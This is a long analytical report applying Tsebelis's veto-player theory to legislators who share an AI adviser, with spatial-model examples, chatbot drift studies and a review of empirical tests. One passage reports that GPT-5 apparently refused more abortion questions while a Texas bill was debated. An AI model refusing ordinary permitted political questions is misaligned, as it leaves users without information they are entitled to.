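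With a cautious adviser, heavy use has the opposite effect. Suppose the status quo and the adviser are both at 20. The President ignores the advice and stays at 70, the Senate gives it a weight of 0.2 and moves to 28, and the House gives it a weight of 0.9 and moves to 24. The House, which the other two used to absorb, is now the main barrier to change. It will accept nothing above 28, so the winset shrinks from 20 points to 8.

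How much one branch can do alone therefore depends on where the adviser's point lies. When it is inside the core, the winset grows only if the advice moves the branch that sets the limit. That branch is the Senate, so if the Senate ignored the system, the winset from 20 would not change. When the adviser's point is 10, any single branch that follows the advice closely enough can block every increase in strictness. Even the President, who initially wanted the strictest rules of the three, would do so by giving the advice a weight of about 0.83.

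## What changes inside a chamber whose members share the adviser?

This report has so far treated each chamber as one person with a single ideal point. A real chamber is a collective veto player with many members, and if they all consult the adviser, it draws them toward one another as well as toward the other branches. Tsebelis expects that greater cohesion within a chamber tends to shrink the winset, so this might partly offset the increase in the winset that comes from drawing the branches together.

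On a single issue, at least under simple majority rule, the spread of members' positions doesn't matter because the median member still decides every vote. If all members give the advice the same weight, the median moves just as the single officeholder did in the earlier model, so the earlier results still hold.

If members give the adviser's position different weights, the median can move even though the median member ignores the advice. For example, suppose three members are at 40, 60 and 90, and the adviser is at 50. If only the member at 90 follows the advice, giving it a weight of 0.9, that member moves to 54 and the median falls from 60 to 54.

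### Shifting majorities

With two issues there is usually no such median member. Suppose the House has three equal blocs, any two of which make a majority. The light bloc wants strictness 20 and an enforcement budget of 20, the strict bloc wants 50 and 20, and the spending bloc wants 20 and 60. The status quo is 30 on both.

The light and strict blocs would agree to cut the budget to any level above 10. The light and spending blocs would agree to cut strictness to any level above 10. The strict and spending blocs would agree to raise both, to just short of strictness 46 and budget 42. Whatever passed, some other majority would want to change it again. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* likewise shows that when a seven-member legislature decides two issues by simple majority, every policy can lose to another.

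Social choice theorists measure the room for such manoeuvres with a circle called the yolk. A line across the policy map is a median line if a majority of members lie on it or to one side, and a majority lie on it or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. For the three blocs, it is the largest circle that fits inside their triangle, with its centre C at strictness 30 and budget 30 and a radius r of 10. C is the closest thing the chamber has to an ideal point, though r would be zero for a single person.

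In his 1995 article, Tsebelis uses the yolk to put a limit on what a chamber can do. If the status quo is at distance d from C, every policy that can beat it lies within d + 2r of C. The reasoning resembles the proof of the absorption rule:

1. Suppose a policy X beats the status quo. Draw the line halfway between the two, at right angles to the line that joins them. A majority of members must lie on X's side of it.
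2. Some median line therefore runs parallel to the halfway line, either on top of it or further on in X's direction.
3. The yolk touches that median line, so the median line lies at most r beyond C. The halfway line can't lie further out than that either.
4. If the halfway line ran exactly through C, X would be as far from C as the status quo is, namely d. Each step the halfway line takes outward carries X two steps, so X is at most d + 2r from C.

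In the example, d is zero and the limit is 20, which is exactly how far each of the three majorities can move policy. If the adviser's point is C and every member gives it a weight of 0.5, the triangle's sides halve, r falls to 5, and no majority can move policy more than 10 points. The proportional effect is smaller when the status quo lies further out. With d = 10 and r = 2, the same advice lowers the limit from 14 to 12.

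A smaller outer limit does not always mean a smaller winset. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* notes that the winset also contains every policy within d − 2r of C. With d = 10, the radius of that guaranteed circle grows from 6 to 8 as the outer limit shrinks from 14 to 12. The winset loses its outlying parts and may gain some nearer the centre, until at r = 0 it matches the winset of one person at C. A cohesive chamber mainly loses the ability to move policy further from its own centre than it already is.

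### How small changes disappear

That ability matters most when the status quo lies between the branches. Suppose there is also a President who wants strictness 80 and budget 40, and a Senate, treated as one person, that wants 80 and 20. The status quo is now strictness 45 and budget 30. If the House were one person at C, nothing could pass, because the status quo lies inside the triangle formed by the three positions. But the House is three blocs, and the light and strict blocs, the President and the Senate all prefer strictness 45.5 and budget 28.5 to the status quo, so that change can pass. Tsebelis had this sort of change in mind when he explained why modest health laws passed after President Clinton's plan failed.

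Suppose all of them consult an adviser whose point is C, which is a corner of the triangle and so lies in the core of the three. The earlier proof would then guarantee that the winset could not shrink if every player were a single person, but the guarantee fails because the House is divided. The winset shrinks as the weight rises, and at 0.25 it is empty. At 0.5 the President is at strictness 55 and budget 35, and the Senate is at 55 and 25. Whichever two blocs make the majority, their positions and those of the President and the Senate surround the status quo, so any change makes at least one of them worse off.

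Change becomes possible again once the weight passes 0.7, because the President and the Senate then both want strictness below 45. At 0.8, with the budget unchanged, all the branches would accept any cut that keeps strictness above 35. Moderate weights prevent change in this example because a law inside the triangle could change only through the blocs' disagreement, which the advice reduces from the start. The branches also converge, but that doesn't make change possible until the triangle has shrunk enough to leave the status quo outside it.

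When the status quo lies outside the triangle, the balance is usually different. Suppose the adviser's point is on the line from the status quo through the chamber's centre, a distance D beyond the centre. The chamber can move policy at most 2(d + r) in that direction. A weight of w increases d by wD and reduces r by wr, so this maximum grows whenever D is larger than r. If D is 20 points and the yolk's radius r is 2, the increase in d is ten times the reduction in r.

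### How big the yolk is

*Centripetal forces in spatial voting* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1988) gives reasons to expect a small yolk in most chambers. On two issues, the yolk's radius is at most half that of a circle drawn round all the members, and fewer than a quarter of the members can lie inside the yolk. Adding two members on opposite sides of the yolk never enlarges it. If members' positions roughly follow a bell curve around a centre, r is small compared with their spread, so the adviser has little to remove.

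Tsebelis notes, however, that the number of distinct positions matters, not the number of members. With three disciplined blocs, the House in the example has a yolk of radius 10 whether it has three members or several hundred. Cohesion should therefore matter most in a chamber with a few disciplined parties and no lasting majority.

If two of the parties form a lasting coalition, the yolk no longer applies, because each partner counts as a veto player. An adviser whose point lies between the partners makes change easier, as it did between branches.

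A smaller yolk also limits how far leaders can move the result by arranging the order of votes. Feld and colleagues report that when members vote strategically on a series of amendments, the result stays within 4r of the yolk's centre, where r is its radius, provided the centre is itself an option. If shared advice cuts r from 2 points to 1, this limit falls from 8 points to 4.

### Supermajorities reverse the effect

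The argument so far assumes that half the members plus one can pass a bill. Many decisions need a larger majority, and disagreement among members then protects the status quo. Miller's *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (2014) shows that on a single issue the protected policies lie between two members, called pivots. One pivot's vote completes the majority required to move policy in one direction, and the other's completes the majority required to move it in the opposite direction.

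Suppose a Senate has 100 members spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a bill needs 60 votes. Moving a policy upward requires the vote of the senator at about 40, and moving it downward requires the vote of the senator at about 60, so no policy between them can change. An adviser at 50 with a weight of 0.5 moves those two senators to 45 and 55, which halves the locked range. The next table gives approximate figures for three voting rules, including the highest policy that could replace a status quo of 20.

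| Votes needed | Locked range without advice | Locked range at w = 0.5 | Highest replacement for 20, without advice | Highest replacement for 20, at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 50 only | 50 only | 80 | 80 |
| 60 of 100 | 40 to 60 | 45 to 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Two-thirds | 33 to 67 | 42 to 58 | 47 | 63 |

Simple majority rule gains nothing here, because the median senator was at 50 already. The stricter the rule, the more the advice loosens it.

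The quantity that changes is what Tsebelis calls "q-cohesion". On one issue, q-cohesion is higher when the median member is closer to the pivot. He finds that the winset under a qualified majority is larger when q-cohesion is higher. In an appendix he extends this to two issues. When a qualified majority can change the status quo, every policy it can adopt usually lies within a circle centred on a notional pivot, with the status quo on the circle's edge.

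Suppose the chamber's centre is 10 points from the status quo and this pivot lies between them, 4 points from the centre. The circle's radius is then 6. If the members move halfway toward the centre, the pivot is 2 points from it and the radius grows to 8. Under simple majority rule, the same move lowered the limit from 14 to 12.

Because of the filibuster, Tsebelis treats the American Senate as a supermajority chamber for every important bill. He uses this to explain David Mayhew's finding that unified governments pass no more major laws than divided ones. If he is right, a shared adviser could allow more laws to pass without any seat changing hands, by bringing the sixtieth senator's position closer to the median senator's.

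However, most of a chamber could adopt the adviser's view without making the law any easier to change, because the advice has to reach the right senators. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* gives an example with seven legislators on a line, in which the three furthest to the right move beyond the old spectrum while the two on the left stay put. If change needs five of the seven votes, only a small part of the range of policies that couldn't be changed before opens to change, because the third legislator has barely moved. If it needs six, none of that range opens, because the second legislator has not moved.

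Some chambers that formally decide by simple majority also belong in this group. The European Parliament needs an absolute majority of all its members to propose certain amendments, so two-thirds of those present must agree when a quarter of members are absent, and all of them must agree when half are absent. A party that opposes every bill has a similar effect. In Tsebelis's example, four of six equal parties must agree to pass a bill, but one party always votes no, so the four must come from the other five. An adviser that brings those five closer together makes bills easier to pass, even if the sixth never consults it.

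### Overriding a veto

A veto override also depends on a pivotal member, and here convergence within the legislature weakens the President. Suppose a one-chamber Congress has members spread evenly from 0 to 100, the status quo is 20, and the President wants 15 and so vetoes any increase. Congress prefers 50. A two-thirds override needs the vote of the member at about 33, who is 13 points from the status quo and 17 from the bill, and so votes to sustain the veto. Congress can win this member's vote by lowering the bill to just under 47.

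The midpoint between 20 and 50 is 35. An adviser at 50 brings the pivotal member past that point once the weight exceeds about 0.1, and Congress can then enact 50 over the veto, even if the President never consulted the adviser. Miller makes the general point, without an adviser, that a legislature that simply passes its favourite bill succeeds more often as the override pivot gets closer to the median. When the two houses of Congress vote separately, the more extreme of their override pivots determines whether an override succeeds, so both houses would have to converge.

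### Which effect is likely to be stronger

In a legislature like the American one, these effects mostly suggest that policy would become less stable. The House is large and its members' positions vary, so its yolk is probably small, and both the filibuster and the override rule make policy easier to change when members' positions converge. More stable policy is most plausible in a chamber with a few disciplined parties, simple majority rule and a new majority for each bill, and even there mainly for existing laws that lie between the branches' positions. A government with a lasting coalition fits the earlier model of individual players.

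These results depend on the model's geometry. The yolk gives only outer limits on the winset, so two chambers with the same r can have quite different winsets, and neither the circles nor the absorption rule applies to members who weigh the issues differently. Assuming that all members give the adviser equal weight is also a simplification. One party may adopt the system while its rival avoids it, which could make each party more cohesive and leave the gap between them as wide as before.

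Legislators also don't always vote for the policy they prefer. As Miller points out, Congress sometimes passes a popular bill in the hope that the President will veto it and take the blame. Members who do this want the conflict more than the law, so an adviser that persuaded both sides to favor the same policy would not give them a reason to stop.

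## What happens when the shared system is updated?

So far the adviser's point has stayed fixed. A developer can move it by releasing a new version of the model or rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape the model's answers. Everyone who relies on the system then gets different advice at about the same time.

Elections rarely shift all the branches together, because House seats come up every two years, the presidency every four and each Senate seat every six. Tsebelis notes that when veto players span the whole political spectrum, nothing can change unless the status quo has become "anachronistic", so that all of them want to move it in the same direction. Normally that takes an outside event, such as the oil shock of the 1970s. An update to a shared adviser could align them in the same way, even when only the advice has changed.

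### A fifteen-point update

Suppose the adviser's point is 50 and all three officeholders give it a weight of 0.8. The President is then at 54, the House at 52 and the Senate at 46. A law at 50 is locked because it lies between the Senate and the President.

Now the developer releases a version that favours stricter rules, and the adviser's point moves to 65. The President moves to 66, the House to 64 and the Senate to 58, so all three now want stricter rules than the law at 50 provides. The Senate, which is closest to the law, accepts anything up to 66, and the other two would go further, so all three prefer any policy between 50 and 66 to the current law. Without the adviser, they would have stayed at 70, 60 and 30 and could not have agreed to change the law.

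An update opens a law to change if it moves the officeholders farther than the law's distance from the trailing edge of the core, which is the end the adviser's point is moving away from. Here the trailing edge is the Senate's position of 46, and the law is 4 points ahead of it. The update moves every officeholder by the weight times the shift, or 0.8 × 15 = 12 points. The Senate therefore ends up 8 points past the law, and the winset is 16 points long.

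At a weight of 0.5, the same update leaves this law unchanged. The Senate has the lowest position, 40, which is 10 points below the law, and the update moves everyone up by only 7.5 points. The Senate ends at 47.5, still wants looser rules than the law provides, and vetoes any increase.

| Weight (w) | Core before the update | Shift needed to unlock a law at 50 | Winset from 50 after a shift of 15 |
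|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35 to 65 | more than 60 (off the scale) | nothing |
| 0.5 | 40 to 60 | more than 20 | nothing |
| 0.6 | 42 to 58 | more than 13.3 | 50 to 52 |
| 0.8 | 46 to 54 | more than 5 | 50 to 66 |
| 0.9 | 48 to 52 | more than 2.2 | 50 to 73 |
| 1 | 50 only | any | 50 to 80 |

The required shift falls quickly as the weight rises because a higher weight makes each update move the officeholders further. It has also already narrowed the core, so a smaller move is enough to leave the law unprotected.

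An update can also protect existing laws from change. At a weight of 0.8, all three officeholders would have relaxed a law at 62 before the update, but afterwards it is inside the new core, which runs from 58 to 66. If every existing law had settled inside the old core, a shift of more than 10 points in the system's position would open all of them to change.

These figures assume that new advice replaces old advice, so each officeholder's position is a mix of their original view and the latest recommendation. If earlier advice has permanently changed what officeholders think, the update starts from their advised positions instead. At a weight of 0.5, those are 60, 55 and 40, and the update moves them to 62.5, 60 and 52.5. This puts the Senate's position past the law, so policies between 50 and 55 can pass. Officeholders who have used the system for years could be easier to move than the table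 shows.

An update toward stricter rules can change the law only if the Senate also uses the system. If the Senate ignores it and stays at 30, it vetoes any increase from 50, so using different systems in different branches is a possible safeguard. An update toward looser rules could still change the law, because the Senate already wants looser rules. At a weight of 0.8, the President and the House would agree to loosen them once the adviser's point fell below 45.

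### Whether real updates change the answers

The clearest case of a deliberate change is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. When a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

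The New York Times then tested Grok more systematically, asking it 41 political questions under the successive system prompts that xAI had used (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By July 11, 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to an extract that FlowingData (2025) published. So a developer that tries to move the adviser's point one way may move it the other way on some issues. On a map with several issues, one update can open unrelated laws to change in opposite directions.

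Changes in other chatbots have been smaller. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions based on real regulatory changes, every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. It included questions whose answers should not depend on the news, so that a change in those answers would suggest a change in the model rather than an effect of the campaign. The study found gradual drifts and sudden shifts. Some matched announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that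 only Grok had changed much in response to politics in Washington.

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, comes closest to the situation of an officeholder who opens an ordinary chat window. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, he asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5. He found three changes in the services that left little or no trace on the screen:

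- The chatbot of the French company Mistral changed when the provider moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The average size of its scores for presidential actions fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and its confidence, on a five-point scale, fell from about 4 to 3. Both stayed down for the rest of the month.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out, then went back to normal. Vasilyev could not find the cause.
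- Claude Sonnet 5 rated the reforms as less effective and less contested on six days when it also reported a different cutoff date for its knowledge. Its scores for past presidential actions hardly changed.

The judgments were otherwise stable. Two chatbots asked on the same day disagreed on whether an action was good or bad in only about 4% of cases. For most chatbots, waiting a month changed a score less than switching to another chatbot did.

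The Mistral and Opus changes made the answers milder and less certain without turning support into opposition. If officeholders rely less on a hesitant adviser, an update like this lowers the weight they give it but may leave its point unchanged. With the adviser's point at 50 and a weight of 0.8, the three officeholders would agree to raise a law at 44 to anything below 48. If the weight falls to 0.5, the Senate's preferred point drops back to 40, and the three can no longer agree to change the law. A more convincing version would raise the weight, so an update can open laws to change even if the adviser's recommendations stay the same.

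A system may also stop answering. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared to refuse more questions about abortion while the Texas legislature was debating an abortion medication bill, and that the refusal rate returned to normal a week later. They do not claim to know why. In the model, a refusal sets the weight to zero on that issue, so officeholders return to their own positions until the refusals end. Metaxa and Engler also point out that developers do not consistently disclose changes to system prompts, so a legislator might not know that the advice had changed.

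None of these tests measured whether officeholders changed position, and the scores given to past policies do not convert into points on the regulation scale. But apart from Grok's, the documented changes are mostly small. Small changes would allow a law to be changed only if officeholders gave the system a very high weight or the law was already near the edge of the core.

Updates may also reach the branches on different days. Mistral moved its users over in phases that began on September 14, and Vasilyev's account switched on September 27. In the example, if the President and the House get the new version first, the Senate is still at 46 and vetoes any increase. The law can change only once the Senate's version changes too, so a staggered release delays the effect but doesn't prevent it.

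Users of the same system may get different advice. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned toward the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

The model can include this kind of personalisation by supposing that each officeholder's advice lies a fraction k of the way from the adviser's point to that officeholder's own position. This has the same effect as lowering the weight from w to w(1 − k). If k were 0.1, a weight of 0.8 would act like 0.72, and the 15-point update would open policies from 50 to about 60 to change, instead of 50 to 66. The project measured only a slight slant, and personalisation of that size would weaken an update's effect without removing it.

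### Who picks the new policy

When an update opens a range of policies, which one becomes law depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis explains the agenda setter's advantage with a figure showing two veto players, A and B, in a two-issue policy space. Each accepts any policy inside a circle centred on its own ideal point and passing through the status quo. The winset is the lens-shaped area where the circles overlap. Whichever player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer chooses the point inside the other's circle that is closest to its own ideal point.

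On the earlier map, suppose the President wants strictness 80 and the Senate wants 20, both want an enforcement budget of 20, and the status quo is strictness 50 with no budget. Strictness would be about 56 if the President set the agenda and about 44 if the Senate did, with a budget of 20 in either case. These two outcomes are at opposite edges of the lens.

On the single scale, with the status quo at 20 and the adviser at 50, the gap between the President's and the Senate's proposals widened up to a weight of 0.5 and then narrowed, reaching 8 points at a weight of 0.8.

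After the update to 65, with a weight of 0.8 and the law at 50, the Senate would propose 58, the House 64 and the President just under 66. The choice of agenda setter therefore changes the law by at most 8 points, while the update raises it by at least 8 points whoever proposes. At full weight, all three would propose 65. In this case the developer's decision would affect the law more than the choice of proposer, even though the developer may not have had regulation in mind. The developer has no right to propose a law, so it is not an agenda setter in Tsebelis's sense.

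In practice the American President cannot make such an offer. Congress writes the bill, and the President can only accept or reject it. Tsebelis notes that when President Clinton's health care plan reached Congress, the committees considered so many contradictory changes that the plan was abandoned. When the two houses pass different versions of a major bill, a conference committee with members from both writes a compromise, which each house must accept or reject without changes. In the example, the House and Senate members of the committee would bargain between 58 and 64, and the result would depend on who sat on the committee and how it voted. Tsebelis adds that if a committee's members can make binding agreements, its proposal will be close to what a single person at its centre would choose.

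### Possible change and fast change

The winset contains the policies that can pass, but it does not show how long they will take. An update can change everyone's advice overnight, but an American bill must still pass both houses in identical form, and the President then has ten days to sign or veto it. *Bicameral Negotiations* (Tsebelis and Money 1995) describes how a French bill shuttles between the two houses until they agree or a stopping rule ends the process. Close agreement should reduce the number of rounds, but committee work, readings and votes take time even when nobody objects.

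Chambers that can only delay a bill, such as the House of Lords, also matter here, although Tsebelis's theory leaves them out. If the Lords did not use the shared system and an update led the other players to agree on a new law, the Lords could still delay it.

A delay matters more when the advice may change back. Claude Opus 5's neutral period ended within a week, less time than a President has to consider a bill. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that an update in July 2025 pushed Grok's answers sharply to the left and that xAI reversed it within days. If the developer in the example restores the old version while the bill is still in committee, the Senate returns to 46 and votes against it.

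Once the bill has passed, the change is harder to undo. Suppose the House sets the agenda and the law moves from 50 to 64. If the developer then restores the old version and everyone keeps using it, all three officeholders want looser rules, and the House can pass a second law at 52. But if they distrust the system and stop using it, their positions return to 70, 60 and 30. The law then stays at 64 because the President vetoes any cut and the Senate vetoes any increase, even though the three could not have agreed to pass it without the adviser.

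## Do governments change more policy when veto players are closer together?

The model's results are only as reliable as the theory behind them. Political scientists have tested that theory on labour laws, taxes, budgets, inflation and the output of the US Congress. Most found that governments change policy more when their veto players are closer together, but the effect looks modest and the measures of closeness are crude.

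### Labour laws in Western Europe

The best-known test is Tsebelis's own *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), which counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He drew them from the International Labour Organization's legal database and an encyclopedia of labour law.

He compared these counts with the policy distance between each government's veto players, measured mainly on scales where experts placed parties from left to right. The veto players were the coalition partners, any president with a veto, and any upper chamber that had a veto and a different party composition from the lower house. On a left-right line, only the distance between the two outermost players matters, so the absorption rule is built into the measure.

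Tsebelis found that governments passed fewer significant laws when their veto players were further apart. He controlled for how long each government lasted, since a longer one has more time to pass laws, and for how much it differed from its predecessor, since a sharper difference gives it more to change. The relationship was stronger in coalitions where every partner's seats were needed for a majority. That makes sense, because a partner whose seats aren't needed may sometimes let a law pass that it dislikes.

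The effect is small, however. According to Ganghof, the most divided government produced on average about one labour law fewer than a single-party government. He adds that much of the result comes from four unusual governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which had been in office for a very long time. Without these four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

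The theory gives a reason to expect a weak average effect, since a large winset permits policy change but does not cause it. Tsebelis explained the implications for law-making in a chapter of Döring's *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe* (1995).

| Parties in government | Many significant laws | A moderate number | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | possible | possible | possible |
| Two or three | not expected | possible | possible |
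| More than three | not expected | not expected | possible |

Single-party governments may change policy a little or a lot. Tsebelis gives the example of Japan, where one party had governed for so long that it mostly liked the existing policies, which it had made itself. When the 1973 energy crisis came, it changed policy quickly and drastically. United and divided governments can therefore change policy by similar amounts on average, even when the most they could change it differs a lot. If a shared adviser brought officeholders closer together, the theory would predict a higher limit on how much they could change policy, but they might seldom reach it.

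Ganghof's most serious objection is that the experts' fixed left-right scores can't capture changes in which laws politicians support. He distinguishes the outcomes politicians want, such as low unemployment, from the laws they support to achieve them. Politicians can keep the same goals but support different laws when their beliefs about what works change. Ganghof also suspects that if the test had failed, researchers would have blamed the scores and kept the theory. If so, the test's success is only weak evidence for the theory.

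That last step is too harsh, because random errors in the scores would be more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one. But his point about beliefs matters a lot for shared advice. The labour-law study compares coalitions of like-minded parties with coalitions of distant ones. It has no data on the same officeholders moving closer together, which is the change modelled in this reference.

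### Tax cuts after 1986

The tax rate cuts that followed the US tax reform of 1986 come closer to that situation. In *Why Did All but Two OECD Countries Initiate Tax Reform*, Hallerberg and Basinger (1996) studied changes in corporate and top income tax rates from 1986 to 1990 in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They concluded that capital could by then move across borders easily enough to force governments to respond to the American cuts. In a 1998 article, they reported that governments with one veto player cut rates more than governments with several.

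Tsebelis counts this as support for his theory, and notes that single-party governments cut decisively whether left or right. The Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to those of Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives in Britain.

Ganghof argues that left-wing parties wanted to cut taxes on companies and high earners because finance ministers had changed their minds about what high rates would do to their economies. If the American reform persuaded parties of the left and right in different countries, it should also have persuaded coalition partners within the same country, so the number of veto players should hardly have mattered. He reports evidence for this from his own research. One of his cases is Australia, where the cuts passed even though the Senate could veto tax bills.

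For example, suppose the corporate tax rate is 50%, and one coalition partner wants 45% while the other wants 55%. The current rate lies between them, so nothing can change. Then news from abroad persuades each to want a rate 15 points lower. They now want 30% and 40%, and both would accept any rate between 30% and 50%. The partners are still ten points apart, so a researcher who measured only the distance between them would have predicted no change.

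If Ganghof is right, the tax cuts are poor evidence that counting vetoes predicts who will change policy most. They are better evidence for the effect of updating a shared adviser, since one source of new beliefs moved many parties in the same direction at about the same time. But the comparison is imperfect, because finance ministers were responding to a real change in the world economy and could argue about it with their own officials and economists.

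### Spending, deficits and inflation

The political scientist Kathleen Bawn studied German budgets under several coalitions, sorting items into those the Social Democrats favoured and those the Christian Democrats favoured. When the Social Democrats joined the Christian Democrats in government in 1966, spending on the Social Democrats' items rose significantly. In 1969 the Social Democrats became the larger partner in a new coalition with the Free Democrats, but spending on the Social Democrats' items stayed level.

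Tsebelis points out that this fits his theory as well as Bawn's hypothesis that the Free Democrats wanted to reduce spending. The Social Democrats could block cuts and the Free Democrats could block increases, so the existing level was in the core. The status quo was also clearer in Bawn's study than in most, because she could use the previous year's budget. By contrast, a new labour law may replace parts of several older ones, which makes it hard to tell how far it moved policy.

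Deficits allow a sharper test because a rival theory predicts something different. Many economists had argued that governments with many parties should run high deficits, because each party in a coalition pushes for its own spending and none has a reason to hold back. Tsebelis expects such governments to keep whatever deficits they already have. For Switzerland, which has many veto players and low deficits, the rival theory predicts high deficits, while Tsebelis's predicts that deficits will stay low.

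Robert Franzese studied deficits in rich countries and found the pattern Tsebelis expected. Countries with many veto players kept their past fiscal patterns, so Italy had high debt and high deficits while Switzerland had low debt and low deficits. Single-party governments moved away from past patterns in both directions. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Inflation tended to stay low in rich federal countries and high in developing federal countries.

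These results are more persuasive than a count of laws because they could have supported the rival theory. But federalism is only a rough proxy for veto players, and policies can persist for many other reasons, such as voters' habits or the cost of servicing old debt. If vetoes explain the persistence, convergence between veto players would make both Swiss restraint and Italian excess easier to reverse.

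Case studies give broader but looser support. R. Kent Weaver and Bert Rockman edited a volume comparing countries in thirteen policy areas, and Tsebelis reports that multiparty parliamentary systems responded to shocks much as presidential systems did. Dividing governments into presidential and parliamentary would not have predicted this similarity.

### Divided government in the United States

The United States is an awkward case. Its government is unified when one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and divided otherwise. The veto players are further apart under divided government, so it should produce fewer important laws. But in *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew counted the important laws passed since the Second World War and found no significant difference between unified and divided government.

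Tsebelis replies that the filibuster makes the parties bargain even when government is unified. When he wrote in 2000, the minority party had held enough Senate seats to block a bill this way since 1979. A president was unlikely to veto a bill that both parties supported, and Congress probably had the two-thirds majorities to override such a veto. Under this account, the distance between the parties in the Senate matters most, and it remains even when one party controls the House, Senate and presidency.

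The reply came after the finding it explains, but it implies a testable prediction that a party with sixty senators should be able to pass major laws alone. Democrats and their allies reached sixty seats in 2009, and the Senate passed President Obama's health care law that December with sixty votes and no Republican support. This fits the prediction, though one law is weak evidence. The reply is weaker for the first decades of Mayhew's period because senators used the filibuster much less then, even though ending one was harder and took two-thirds of the Senate until 1975.

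Sarah Binder objected to counting only the laws that passed. Suppose Congress passes 20 important laws under unified government when the country faces 30 pressing problems, and 20 under divided government when it faces 50. The totals are equal, but the success rate falls from 67% to 40%. Binder's data also included laws that might have passed, and she found that divided government reduced the share that did. Tsebelis considers hers the better data.

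Cameron, in *Veto Bargaining* (2000), agrees with Mayhew that divided government does not reduce the number of laws, but argues that it changes their content by leading to more bargaining over vetoes. The theory concerns the size of possible policy changes, which a count of laws measures poorly. In the earlier example, the adviser let the House move policy almost twice as far with a single bill, but a researcher counting laws would record one law either way.

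Counting all laws, rather than only significant ones, could even reverse the result. In his chapter in Döring's volume, Tsebelis predicts that a parliament that passes fewer significant laws will pass more minor ones, because it has time left for them.

### Which vetoes count, and why players leave them unused

Researchers who apply the theory have to decide who the veto players are, and that choice can determine the result. Ganghof's example is Giuliano Bonoli's study of pension reform. As a single veto player, the British government should have passed its plan easily, but it made large concessions. Bonoli then divided the executive into separate players, so that the veto explanation fit again. Ganghof thinks ministers may simply have learned that their plan would be costly.

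Statistical studies have the same problem. Some indexes of veto players count two types and others count as many as ten, and they rank countries differently. With so many indexes, at least one is likely to correlate with whatever a researcher wants to explain. Studies also disagree about the direction of the effect. Joel Hellman found that in countries leaving communism, governments with more parties made larger economic reforms.

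Tsebelis's own rules are stricter, but they treat all veto players as equally willing to accept a small improvement. Ganghof doubts this, particularly for opposition parties. Voters tend to reward the government when a reform passes, so an opposition party that controls an upper chamber may refuse a bill it mildly prefers to the current law.

He measures this reluctance with a "sacrifice ratio", which is the largest distance a player will tolerate between its ideal point and the new law, divided by the distance between its ideal point and the current law. Tsebelis's theory assumes a ratio of one. In the running example, the Senate's ideal point is 30 and the current law is at 20, so a Senate with a ratio of one accepts anything from 20 to 40. With a ratio of 0.6, it accepts only policies within six points of its ideal, from 24 to 36.

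Rivalry can cancel the effect of convergence from shared advice. Suppose the adviser moves the Senate from 30 to 40, but an election is near and the Senate's ratio falls from 1 to 0.5. The Senate now accepts policies from 30 to 50. This range is 20 points long, as it was before the advice, but it lies higher on the scale.

Governing parties have the opposite incentive. A small partner that wants to stay in office may accept a law slightly worse for it than the status quo, which gives it a ratio above one. In *Government Status and Legislative Behaviour*, Ganghof and Bräuninger build this into a spatial model and conclude that government parties should be the most accommodating and opposition parties the least. They examine this in Denmark, Finland, Germany and Australia.

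Australia shows that opposition control alone isn't enough to predict obstruction. For most of the time since 1962, small parties and independents have held the decisive votes in its Senate. They had almost no chance of forming a government, so they gained little from making one fail, and they took care not to look obstructive. Coding every upper chamber outside the government's control as a hostile veto player would therefore misclassify Australia.

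Outright vetoes are rare in some systems that seem built for them, a puzzle König and Junge (2010) take up in *Why Don't Veto Players Use Their Power?*, a chapter in a volume on reform that Tsebelis co-edited. One likely reason is that governments anticipate vetoes. A German government that knows the opposition controls the upper chamber can weaken a bill before introducing it, so the threat of a veto can change the law even if no one casts one. Players can also trade concessions on issues that matter more to one side than to the other, a kind of bargaining that Tsebelis's assumptions rule out.

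In the same volume, Bräuninger and Debus (2010) observe in *The Sources of Bipartisan Politics in Parliamentary Democracies* that government and opposition members jointly sponsor considerable shares of the bills in parliamentary systems, including bills that pass. So a low number of vetoes does not show that the players agree, and adopting the same adviser could reduce visible conflict without changing much else.

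### Later tests

Later researchers have mostly added detail to the theory. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labour market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000. He assumed that the responsible minister sets the agenda within the cabinet, and argued that the other veto players limit how far that minister can pursue partisan goals. This assumption brings the theory closer to how cabinets work, since a labour minister and a finance minister from different parties would propose different reforms to the same coalition. West and Lee (2014), in *Veto Players Revisited*, questioned the common assumption that a party behaves like one person.

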